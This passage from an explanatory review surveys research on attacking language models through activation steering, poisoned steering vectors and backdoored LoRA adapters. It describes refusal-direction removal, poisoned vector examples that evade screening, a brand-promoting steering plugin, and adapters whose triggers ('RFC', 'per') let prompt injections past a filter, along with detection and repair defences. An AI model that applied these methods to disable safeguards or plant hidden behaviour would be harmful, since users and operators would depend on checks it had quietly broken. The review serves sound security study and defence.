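Mishra and colleagues experimented on three small chat models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. One intervention suppressed the *refusal direction*, a direction in activation space that strongly affects whether a model refuses a request. Another added a vector that gives the model an "evil" persona. They tried each intervention on ten prompts.

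They first tried to recover text from activations. At each position, they compared the observed activation with the one each token in the vocabulary would have produced there. With ordinary activations, this recovered the original prompts in all three models. With steered activations, no token matched even at the first position. When they chose the closest token each time, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

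This supports the theorem, but the comparison covers only replacement prompts that are as long as the original, with each token in the same place. The first token of a prompt can produce only as many activations as there are vocabulary entries, so a failure there is little evidence of what a long and unusual prompt might do at a later position.

A second experiment allowed longer prompts. The researchers placed between 1 and 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the real request, a known way to weaken refusals through text. In the Llama model, 32 or more examples often stopped the refusals, but adding examples increased the distance between the activations and the steered ones, which was smallest with no examples. If the examples worked in the same way as steering, the distance should have shrunk. In the other models the distance grew less, but no number of examples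 brought the activations close to a match.

Other methods of finding matching prompts also failed. In one attempt, the Llama model received a steered answer in its prompt and copied it word for word, yet the activations behind the copied words still differed from those in the steered run. The prompt already contained the answer, so the copy revealed nothing new, but it shows that a model can produce identical text from different internal states.

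### Similar behaviour from different states

An attacker usually cares about the model's behaviour and doesn't need to match its activations exactly. Suppose the imaginary model had a fourth prompt with an activation of 0.79. The theorem would still hold, because 0.79 is not 0.8, but the two states might lead to the same answer. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to later work.

Their proof also assumes real numbers of unlimited precision, but computers round numbers. If an activation consists of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, there are at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible activations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more prompts of about 2,100 tokens than possible activations, so some of those prompts must share a final activation. The proof therefore can't rule out that some prompt matches a steered state, though this doesn't show that one does. The researchers repeated their tests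 on a Llama model with heavily rounded weights and got similar results. They also exclude "soft tokens", freely chosen input vectors like those in the prompt embeddings that some servers accept, so the theorem doesn't cover clients who are allowed to send such vectors.

On behaviour itself, the paper offers a direct comparison. Mishra and colleagues sent 572 harmful requests to seven models, once without an attack, once with a very simple attack through text, and once with steering. These are the attack success rates for four of the models:

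| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-1b-it | 48% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4% | 93% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91% |

In two of the first three models, text worked almost as well as steering, though it produced different internal states. The last model had extra safety training, which taught it to behave well even while its developers disturbed its activations. The text attack failed completely on this model but steering worked, so a model's vulnerability to steering is a poor predictor of its vulnerability to text.

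The figures are rough. The researchers counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases, so an answer that misunderstood the request would also count. By that measure, 56% of the smallest Qwen model's answers were successes even without an attack. The 0% for the last model comes from one simple text attack, and a better one might have worked.

Prompts also steer a model unevenly over the length of a reply, whereas the usual steering vector has the same strength at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) fed a model the same reply with and without an instruction in the prompt, and treated the difference in activations as the instruction's steering effect. The effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. Interventions whose strength varied by token compared favourably with prompting on two benchmarks, although the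 method's assumptions do not fit every instruction. This shows that vectors can imitate some prompts. A customer limited to text needs a prompt that imitates a given vector, which the study did not look for.

Text can still change a model's internal states considerably. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) found that with enough context a model suddenly reorganises its representations to match a structure that appears only in the prompt. In *Context Is King* (2026), a rule stated in the prompt determined how the model represented a concept, even when the rule contradicted what the model learned in training. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model may represent a piece of information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based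 Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) found that text can overwrite much of the memory of Mamba models, which keep a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens. Pure transformers did not break down in the same way.

In each of these cases the writer chooses the words, and the model computes the resulting state. A customer can therefore influence the activations but cannot apply a vector from a steering experiment. Mishra and colleagues recommend that safety tests report the two kinds of access separately. If steering makes the homework tutor give away its answers, the operator learns what someone with access to the activations could do. To learn what a pupil could do by typing, the operator has to test the tutor with text.

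## What have attacks with steering vectors achieved?

An attacker who can write to a model's activations also needs a vector to add to them. Most studies compute this vector by averaging the activations for each of two sets of examples that differ in one trait, then subtracting one average from the other.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the trait was formality. Two formal letters give the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), with an average of (5, 2). Two casual notes give (1, 2) and (3, 4), with an average of (2, 3). The steering vector is then

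u = (5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1)

If the model's activation is (2, 2) while it answers a question about parking, adding u moves the activation to (5, 1), close to those for the formal letters, and the answer should sound more formal. Adding half of u moves the activation to (3.5, 1.5) and has a milder effect.

The vector also lowers the second number, which is an unintended side effect. The letters and notes may have differed in more than formality, or the model may use some of the same numbers for formality and something else. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and such side effects are common. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) scored 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. Steering one behaviour significantly changed an average of 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point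 scale, whereas random vectors moved the scores by about 0.007.

### The refusal direction

The most important side effect for security is a change in how readily a model refuses requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found the refusal direction by applying the averaging method to harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from every activation largely disabled refusal in chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. *Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2023) used added vectors to undermine other results of safety training in two models, such as truthfulness and the avoidance of toxic language.

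One direction does not account for all refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The direction also depends on training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that teaching a model to begin its refusals in more varied ways can weaken attacks that remove the direction.

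Someone who removes refusal from a downloaded model is like the pupil who steers their own copy of the homework tutor. Several studies from 2026 examine a less obvious danger, where the person applying the vector wants the model to keep refusing.

### Vectors made for harmless purposes

A company might use a steering vector to make its assistant answer in JSON, a format that other software can read. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a vector makes a model less safe. In the test, the developer applies a fixed vector and the attacker sends only text. Mishra and colleagues argue that no prompt reproduces a steered state, but that does not protect the model here, because the developer has already steered it.

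Xiong and colleagues made one vector from requests with and without an instruction to use JSON, and another, for compliance, from harmless requests followed by the opening of either a refusal or a helpful answer. Both vectors worked as intended in three older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. The JSON vector raised the share of answers in valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points, and the compliance vector cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%.

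The researchers then sent 400 undisguised harmful requests. The JSON vector raised the attack success rate on Llama-2 from 0% to 11.5%, and the compliance vector raised it on Llama-3 from 2% to 38.5%. The larger increase is less surprising because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. It was made from harmless examples to reduce refusals, and it reduced them for harmful requests too. The JSON vector has no such connection to refusal, so its smaller effect is better evidence of an unexpected side effect.

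Steering also made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. One automated method succeeded on 77% of requests to the unsteered Llama-2, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. With two other methods, tested on only 50 requests, the JSON vector added just two or three successes.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that the vectors act mainly on the first few words of an answer. Safety training makes a model likely to begin with something like "I'm sorry", but a model that has written a different opening, such as the bracket at the start of a JSON file, tends to continue from it. Consistent with this, the predictions of the steered and unsteered models differed most over the first few tokens. They also report that steering moved about 60% of harmful prompts into the region of harmless ones in a late layer. This percentage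 is only a rough illustration, because they drew the boundary on a two-dimensional map of the activations, and such maps distort distances. In a preliminary test, mixing harmful prompts into the examples used to build the compliance vector reduced the damage.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for a wider range of traits on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The traits included sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Depending on the vector, the attack success rate rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50. The changes were usually below 15 points for plain harmful requests and often above 30 when the researchers added a simple jailbreak. For example, the self-awareness vector raised the success rate on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 4% to 42%,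 and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%.

A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering towards it would affect jailbreaks. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems made the models harder to jailbreak. So did steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, but this also made Qwen models less useful because they refused many harmless requests.

Both studies show weakened safeguards and not a hidden task, and in these cases nobody intended any harm by the vector.

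### How much does overlap with refusal explain?

Li and colleagues propose that a vector weakens refusal when it points partly away from the refusal direction. They measure this with cosine similarity, which ranges from 1 for two vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones:

cos(u, r) = (u · r) / (‖u‖ ‖r‖)

In the formality example, suppose the refusal direction is r = (0, 1), so that a higher second number means a stronger tendency to refuse. The vector (3, −1) has a cosine similarity of −1/√10, or about −0.32, with r. Making the model more formal would therefore make it somewhat less likely to refuse.

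In five of the six models, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in how much the vectors helped or hindered one of the simple jailbreaks. In the smallest model, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, it explained 2%. The same amount of similarity also changed the success rate more in the larger Qwen models.

If overlap is the cause, subtracting it should restore the refusals. For a refusal direction r of length 1, the subtraction is

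u′ = u − (u · r) r

This turns (3, −1) into (3, 0), so the vector still adds formality but no longer changes the refusal number. When Li and colleagues did this to their vectors, the average change in attack success shrank by only about 15 to 25% in the five larger models. Overlap was therefore a good predictor of the change but only a small part of its cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers may recreate the effect on refusal that the subtraction removed.

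Ong and colleagues found that overlap was not even a useful predictor, since similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal in their three models. They point out that any such measure is symmetric, while the side effects of two behaviours on each other can be opposite. In a small Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26% had opposite effects of this kind.

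Ong and colleagues had another model score answers to ordinary and borderline requests, whereas Li and colleagues counted harmful answers and got their clearest result with a jailbreak. Overlap may matter more when a prompt already makes the model more likely to comply. Low similarity still doesn't prove that a vector is safe. Ong and colleagues had more success with a method that estimates how a vector's effect passes through the later layers. Without steering the model, the method correctly predicted in 68 to 78% of cases whether a large side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

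Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, kept the idea of subtracting a direction but searched for a better one. Their method looks for a direction whose removal restores refusals of harmful requests, keeps the intended trait and avoids new refusals of harmless requests. They tested it on vectors for three traits with plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. These are the average attack success rates:

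| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector without the refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vector without the learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction brought the jailbreak success rate close to the unsteered level or below it, including for three kinds of jailbreak that the search had not used. On average, the repaired vectors had 88% to 113% of their original effect on the intended trait. In some tests, refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests rose by about four points. All the original vectors had harmless purposes, so the results don't show whether the method could repair one designed to cause damage.

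### Poisoned steering data

People already share steering vectors and the examples used to make them. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, can load a downloaded vector with a single option, and Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for several open models. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight libraries and platforms that handle such files. They found no digital signatures or hash checks that would reveal tampering, and no monitoring of a vector's effects during use.

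*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that stronger checks on the files would not stop. The attacker publishes a vector for a harmless trait, along with the examples used to make it, a recommended strength and a certificate that lets users confirm that the vector comes from those examples. But the attacker has already replaced some words in the examples, mostly with near-synonyms, so that the difference between the averages also points away from refusal. These changes affect about 4 to 6% of the tokens.

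The certificate doesn't help, because the arithmetic is correct. In the formality example, a careful user who averaged the altered letters and the altered notes, then subtracted one average from the other, would get exactly the published vector. This would confirm where the vector came from, but the user still wouldn't know what else it does.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested four traits (Spanish, French, lower-case text and bold text) on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Across the eight pairs of model and trait, the poisoned vectors reached attack success rates of 20 to 55%, 19 to 51 percentage points above clean vectors at the same strength. Three other language models judged the answers by majority vote and were instructed to count incoherent text as safe, so such text should not have inflated the success rates.

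A user who tried the vectors on harmless prompts would have noticed little. The share of answers with the advertised trait changed by at most 11 percentage points, and the largest changes were improvements. The exception was lower-case text on Gemma, where even the clean vector produced the trait only 14% of the time, so a user would probably have rejected it.

Screening the examples didn't help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged all 128 plainly harmful control prompts and none of the 320 clean texts, but only 17 of the 960 poisoned texts (1.8%). Eleven of those 17 were versions of one sentence about explaining a refrigerator to a child, in which the replacement for "refrigerator" happened to sound alarming.

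This attack also weakens a safeguard, but here the attacker intended it. A school that installed a poisoned "answer in Spanish" vector would see correct Spanish answers to ordinary homework questions. The damage would appear only when a pupil asked for something dangerous, and the attacker would not control what the pupil asked. Preparing the examples requires full access to the target model, which rules out models whose weights are secret. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

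### Defences for shared vectors

Subtracting the refusal direction closed, on average, about 82% of the gap in attack success between poisoned and clean vectors, and changed the advertised trait by at most nine points. It worked much less well against the harmless vectors in Li and colleagues' study, where the figure was 15 to 25%. The difference probably comes from how the vectors lower refusal. Poisoning turns a vector away from the refusal direction. Poisoned vectors had a similarity of 0.22 to 0.59 with the reversed refusal direction, compared with at most 0.10 in absolute value for clean ones, so the subtraction removes most of what the attacker added. A harmless vector that weakens refusal may do so mainly in other ways.

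The test also favours the defender, who removes the same direction that the attacker aimed at. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tried a more cautious attacker who kept the overlap below a limit to avoid detection. In the one pair they tested, this attacker regained at most 9% of the extra success from the poisoning. They did not test attacks that aim at anything other than the refusal direction. They advise testing a shared vector on harmful prompts before using it, since tests of the advertised trait alone would miss the problem.

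Another defence is to use a robust average, which gives less weight to examples far from the centre. An ordinary average weights every example equally, so a group of bad examples can pull it away from the rest. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested this defence on three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and six traits. They first corrupted part of the data by replacing examples with random characters, swapping the labels of the two sets, or inserting examples of a different trait.

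Steering generally tolerated corruption of up to 10 or 20% of the data. Beyond that, random characters still did little harm, while swapped labels mostly shortened the vector and so weakened its effect. Examples of a different trait were more dangerous because they could change the vector's direction and add the unwanted trait to the model's behaviour. This gives an attacker some choice over the model's general tendencies, but not over the task it performs. In a few tests on the two larger models, the inserted examples did not strengthen the unwanted trait.

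One robust average, published by Lee and Valiant in 2022, undid most of the damage and had almost no effect on clean data. It was less reliable when the inserted trait resembled the intended one. In a test that mixed examples of power-seeking into data about wealth-seeking, the method treated genuine examples as outliers and moved the vector further towards power-seeking. Most of the other robust averages did no better than an ordinary average.

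Anderson and colleagues corrupted only a minority of examples. Aidakhmetov and colleagues poisoned their data with about 120 small changes across 40 texts, so there may be no clear group of bad examples for a robust average to discount. Neither study tested robust averaging on that kind of poisoning.

### Misalignment from a narrow vector

In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, most famously insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector can have the same effect without changing the model's weights. They trained a copy of a model on insecure code, ran the original and the copy on the same programming requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. They added the resulting vectors to the original model.

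The study reports the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent. These are its results on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests:

| Model | Original | Trained on insecure code | Original with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2% | 22% | 58% |
| Gemma3-12B | 3% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2% | 1% | 20% |

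The vectors had a larger effect than the training they came from in all six models, and this held on a second set of harmful requests. The steered models were also less likely than the trained copies to add irrelevant code to their answers, so they showed fewer traces of the vectors' origin. Vectors from training on secure code caused no comparable increase in harm, so the effect did not come merely from adding something to the activations.

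These tests cannot show everything that the term "emergent misalignment" implies. Both test sets consist of harmful requests, so a high score means that the model complied when it should have refused. Earlier work on emergent misalignment highlighted a different pattern, in which models volunteered harmful views in reply to open questions while still refusing direct harmful requests. Cao and colleagues' main results are therefore further evidence of weakened refusal, and are interesting because the vectors came from programming data.

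Their tests at different strengths also show that a safeguard failure can turn into corruption as steering gets stronger. With weak steering, Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent harmful answers to 0.3% of requests. The figure rose to 37% at a moderate strength and fell to zero at the highest, where only four of the 313 answers were coherent. An operator who looked only at this figure might think the strongest steering had made the model safe again.

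### Steering towards content the attacker chose

Steering attacks can also change traits other than refusal. *Steering in the Shadows* (Xu, Abaimov and colleagues, 2025) found places in several open-weight models where small changes to the activations grow as the model writes. Changing the activations there produced large shifts in sycophancy, sentiment, invented facts and "evil" behaviour, while the text stayed coherent and the models kept their general abilities. The attacker chooses the trait, but the model still does the user's task, so a model asked to summarise a parking memo would still summarise it, perhaps in a more flattering tone.

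*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), citing Heyman and Vandeputte, notes that a change to the activations can also take the place of an instruction in the prompt. This would suit an attacker who wants the model to favour a brand, because the user would see only a recommendation.

Yan and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker publishes a steering plugin advertised as strengthening refusals of harmful requests. The plugin does this better than comparable plugins without a hidden purpose. But when a user asks for a product recommendation, it also makes the model promote a chosen brand, describe it warmly and play down its competitors. In tests with five models, six brands and three areas of commerce, the attack success rate reached 97.8%. Refusal rates on harmful requests stayed high, so a user who installed the plugin for safety and tested it on such requests would be satisfied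 with it.

Of the steering studies described here, this one is the closest to latent task injection. The prompt doesn't ask the model to promote anything, and the attacker chooses in advance what the model promotes. But the model still does the user's task of recommending a product, and the attacker only biases the recommendation. The study doesn't show a model abandoning the user's request to do an unrelated task.

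The plugin also does more than an ordinary steering vector. It contains a small trained component, absent from a fixed vector, that selects which change to apply based on the model's activations. This lets the plugin leave harmful requests to the safety function and act only on shopping questions. The 97.8% result, the highest in the study, is therefore evidence of what a plugin with access to activations can do, but weak evidence about vectors made by subtracting averages.

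Yan and colleagues propose a defence that monitors activations while the model runs and suppresses unusual changes. It reduced the attack success rate by 80% in the configuration they tested. The operator has to run the defence outside the control of plugins, because plugins in the libraries they audited can read and overwrite activations at any layer.

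## Can a downloaded adapter carry a hidden task?

The shopping plugin needed a component that read the model's activations and determined when to interfere. An adapter can also interfere selectively, using only its added weights, and people already share adapters freely. In May 2025, *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) counted 4,543 adapters on Hugging Face for four popular open models, about 95% of which were LoRA adapters.

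### A small file with conditional effects

A LoRA adapter adds BAx to what a layer produces from an input x. Suppose the original matrix is 4 by 4, so it has 16 entries. The smallest adapter for it has rank 1, which means that B is a single column and A a single row:

B = (2, 0, 0, 1)ᵀ, A = (0, 0, 1, −1)

These eight numbers specify a change to the whole matrix. As with GPT-3, the saving is much larger for the wide matrices of a real model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) put the adapter for Llama-2-7B at about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model, in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*.

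The example also shows why an adapter's effect can depend on the input, unlike a steering vector's. A turns x into one number, and B turns that number into a change in the output. For x = (3, 1, 2, 2), Ax is 2 − 2 = 0, so the adapter adds nothing. For x = (3, 1, 5, 2), Ax is 5 − 2 = 3, so the adapter adds (6, 0, 0, 3). An adapter also stays in the weights until the operator unloads it, while a steering vector works only as long as some software keeps adding it.

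An adapter can therefore carry a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is usually a word or phrase in the prompt, so it is visible in the text. But it isn't an instruction to produce the behaviour, and someone reading the log would have little reason to connect the two. The attacker may type the trigger themselves or choose a phrase that ordinary users will eventually type, such as a politician's name.

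### How much poisoned data is enough?

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that turn a Qwen 2.5 model into a security filter, which labels each prompt as either a prompt injection or benign. The adapters also had a hidden behaviour. If an attack began with a certain citation of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards, the filter labelled it as benign.

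The clean training set had 546 examples, and Lelle added different numbers of poisoned ones. These are the shares of attacks that the trigger got past the filter:

| Poisoned examples added | Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

For the smaller model, 25 poisoned examples made up 4.4% of the training data. The larger model needed only 15, or 2.7%, for a nearly reliable backdoor. The three 100% figures and the first two figures for the smaller model come from single training runs, and the others are averages of three runs.

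Near the threshold, with 22 poisoned examples in the smaller model, the success rate had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between runs. Lelle attributes this variation to which examples each run used. But the random seed that selected the examples also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

The attack was less reliable in some other settings. In Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, 25 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 71% across three runs, one of which reached only about 30%. In the smaller Qwen model, lowering the adapter's rank from 16 to 8 reduced the success rate from 100% to 53% without making the filter worse at its ordinary job.

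In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended strongly on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with size. The comparison of two Qwen models therefore doesn't establish that larger models are always easier to poison.

### What sets the backdoor off

The adapter learned to respond mainly to the token "RFC", rather than to the exact citation or to numbered references in general. Lelle calls this *token-level generalisation*. Lelle placed 42 different phrases in front of the attack prompts and recorded which ones got them past the filter. In the smaller Qwen model with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs worked 96% of the time, and RFC citations without a section number worked 90% of the time. Citations of other technical authorities in the same form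 worked only 17% of the time.

Llama, trained on the same data, learned instead to respond to "per", the first word of the trigger. In the two runs that produced a working backdoor, phrases beginning with "per" activated it 84 to 90% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for other phrases. Even a meaningless phrase beginning with "perfunctory" activated it, because Llama's tokenizer splits off "per" as a separate token.

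A second trigger, a longer phrase of common words that claimed an administrator's permission, produced a narrower backdoor. In the smaller Qwen model, the phrase worked 79% of the time on average, and close variants worked 58 to 70% of the time. No unrelated kind of phrase worked more than 3% of the time. Lelle cannot yet explain why a model learns to respond to one token or to a whole phrase.

Lelle considers token-level generalisation an advantage for the attacker, since a defender who tests citations in general may miss the one word that matters. But it is also a risk for the attacker, because someone could discover by accident that the filter lets through almost any attack beginning with "per".

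To trace where the backdoor acts, Lelle ran the poisoned model but replaced the output of one part of the feed-forward network, in four neighbouring layers, with the clean model's output. This reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 3%. The same replacement in one part of the attention step never brought it below 47%. The comparison used one poisoned adapter, one clean adapter and 30 prompts. The results suggest that the backdoor, though stored in weights, works through activations in a limited part of the network.

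### Ordinary quality tests and targeted tests

A careful user would probably test the adapter on prompts that were not in its training data. In Lelle's single-run comparison, the clean adapter and the one trained with 25 poisoned examples each labelled 111 of 116 such prompts correctly, and each detected 55 of the 60 attacks among them. These results would have given the user no reason to prefer one adapter to the other. As with the poisoned steering vectors, testing the advertised function did not reveal the poisoning.

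This may be easier with a narrow filter than with a general assistant. *JailbreakLoRA* reports that attackers still struggle to keep an adapter good at several ordinary tasks, because the hidden task and the ordinary ones interfere with each other during training. A broad quality test might therefore reveal some damage that Lelle's test could not.

Lelle's targeted test puts each of 21 phrases in front of the 60 known attacks and records the share rₚ that the filter labels benign after phrase p. It then computes the average over all phrases, and the gap between the most effective phrase and that average:

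gap = max rₚ − mean rₚ

For a clean adapter, the average success rate across phrases and the gap between the best phrase's rate and that average should both be close to zero. A narrow backdoor produces a large gap, because one phrase works much better than the rest, and a broad backdoor also raises the average. For the adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples, the best phrase worked every time and the average was 30%, so the gap was 0.70. The clean adapter's gap was about 0.015.

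Lelle set the cut-offs on 34 adapters, of which four were clean and 30 were trained on data with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The test detected all 30 with no false alarms, even when the list left out the exact trigger but included other RFC citations. When the list had no RFC citations, the gap detected 25 and the average 26. The missed adapters had at most 19 poisoned examples in their training data, so their backdoors were unreliable. The same cut-offs correctly classified seven adapters for the larger Qwen model and four for Llama.

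The second trigger was much harder to find. When the list contained nothing like it, three poisoned adapters had gaps of 0.019 to 0.031, while a clean one had a gap of 0.029. The average clearly flagged two of the three. The clean adapter's gap was above the original cut-off of 0.025, so the test would have raised a false alarm. Four clean adapters were evidently too few to show how much clean adapters vary.

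The test takes 1,260 short runs per adapter, compared with 116 for the quality test. Running them takes little computing, but guessing which phrases to try is harder. A tester may also have to guess what the hidden behaviour looks like. Lelle knew what to count because a filter has only two possible answers, but someone testing a homework tutor could not list every way its answers might go wrong.

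### Scanning the weights

A scan of the adapter file avoids the guessing, because it doesn't need to set off the backdoor. Lelle measured the size of the adapter's change to each of 196 weight matrices:

size = ‖BA‖ / √(mn)

Here ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of BA's squared entries, and m and n are the matrix's height and width. In the smaller Qwen model, these sizes varied more between matrices in poisoned adapters than in clean ones. This measure alone separated poisoned from clean adapters in all 34 cases, including those the phrases had missed, and computing it took less than a second on an ordinary processor.

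The scan did not transfer to the larger Qwen model, where a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of 19 such measures detected 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm. Random differences between training runs changed the weights more than the poisoned data did. For Llama, other measures separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. The cut-off for rank 16 also failed at other ranks, missing every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagging every clean one of rank 32.

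Other researchers train a classifier on many labelled examples to recognise poisoned adapters. For *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 adapters and trained a classifier that was 98 to 100% accurate across several kinds of trigger and seven base models. On a sentiment task, it reached 99%, while the best of four older detectors reached 88%. Only one of the older detectors could be applied to adapters trained for following general instructions, and it scored 51%, about the same as guessing.

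In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarised each adapter in 20 numbers and correctly classified all 100 unseen adapters in each of three model families. They first needed 500 labelled adapters for each family. The unseen adapters used the same two types of trigger as the labelled ones, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the method would detect unfamiliar backdoors. The researchers also assume the attacker doesn't try to avoid the detector. Sun and colleagues tried five ways of disturbing adapters to evade their own detector, and report that it still worked.

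These studies do not agree on a single sign of poisoning. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that a poisoned adapter concentrates its change in a few directions. Lelle's measures of concentration gave mixed results, and some did little better than chance. A marketplace could still scan adapters to decide which to examine first, but it would have to calibrate the scan for each base model, and a clean result would not prove an adapter safe.

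Defenders can sometimes repair a backdoored model. A method called Fine-mixing blends the altered weights with clean ones, then retrains the result on a little clean data. In one test by Sun and colleagues, it cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7.2%, and the model remained 96% accurate on its ordinary task. Li and colleagues caution that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stops attacks made at another.

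### Backdoors that survive merging

A backdoor can survive when its adapter is merged with others, which people often do to get several abilities at once. In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues merged one malicious adapter with various useful ones, without further training, and the merged adapters largely kept both the backdoor and the useful abilities. An attacker could therefore add a backdoor to a popular adapter and republish it, and users' good experience with the original would not show that the copy is safe.

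The same problem affects *weight-space task vectors*, which record how training on a task changed a model's weights from θ to θₜ:

τ = θₜ − θ

A user can add τ to another copy of the original model to make it better at the task, or subtract τ to make it worse. An adapter's BA is also a weight difference, restricted to a low rank. Users often compute τ from a fine-tuned model that somebody else published, so a backdoor in that model ends up in τ.

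In *BADTV*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that a backdoor can survive when users add such a vector, subtract it or combine it with others. The subtraction result is the most surprising, because a user might expect subtracting the vector to remove whatever it contained. The attack succeeded almost every time, and the defences they tried failed to detect or remove it. Their tests included image models and five language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The attack mainly targets classification, so it makes the model give a wrong label chosen by the attacker rather than perform a new task.

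Weights can also store the effect of a steering vector. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) took a vector that separates compliance from refusal and wrote its effect into a model's weights. The altered model complies with harmful requests when a trigger is present and otherwise refuses them as before. Forbidding steering software would not prevent this attack, because nothing adds a vector while the model runs. The attack weakens a safeguard, and it spreads through complete models, not adapters.

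Results on one generation of models may not hold for the next. Li and colleagues found that attacks that directly edit weights were much less effective on recent open models. They also found that training on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. An adapter can therefore make a model less safe without anyone intending it, as the JSON steering vector did.

### How much of a task can hide behind a trigger?

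Lelle's backdoor changes a one-word answer. Liu and colleagues tested longer responses in the 2024 version of their study, using an adapter that helps Llama-2-7B write code but also makes it mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI. The model mentioned Amazon in 85% of its answers to such questions, compared with 0% with a clean adapter. With a backdoored mathematics adapter, it did so in 92.5%. The model solved 19.4% of a set of programming problems with the backdoored coding adapter, 19.8% with the clean one and 17.4% with no adapter, so a user would still have seen the promised improvement.

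This is closer to latent task injection, because the attacker chose what the model would write and the user never asked for it. But the count only measures whether a name appears, and an adapter can produce a name without doing anything complicated.

According to *LoRATK*, an attack called TrojanPlugin can make assistants that use software tools issue a command to download something malicious, which is a separate action and not just a biased answer. However, Liu and colleagues found that TrojanPlugin could not reliably preserve both the backdoor and the useful abilities when they applied it to adapters for many different tasks. None of these results shows an adapter carrying out a long hidden task whose later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

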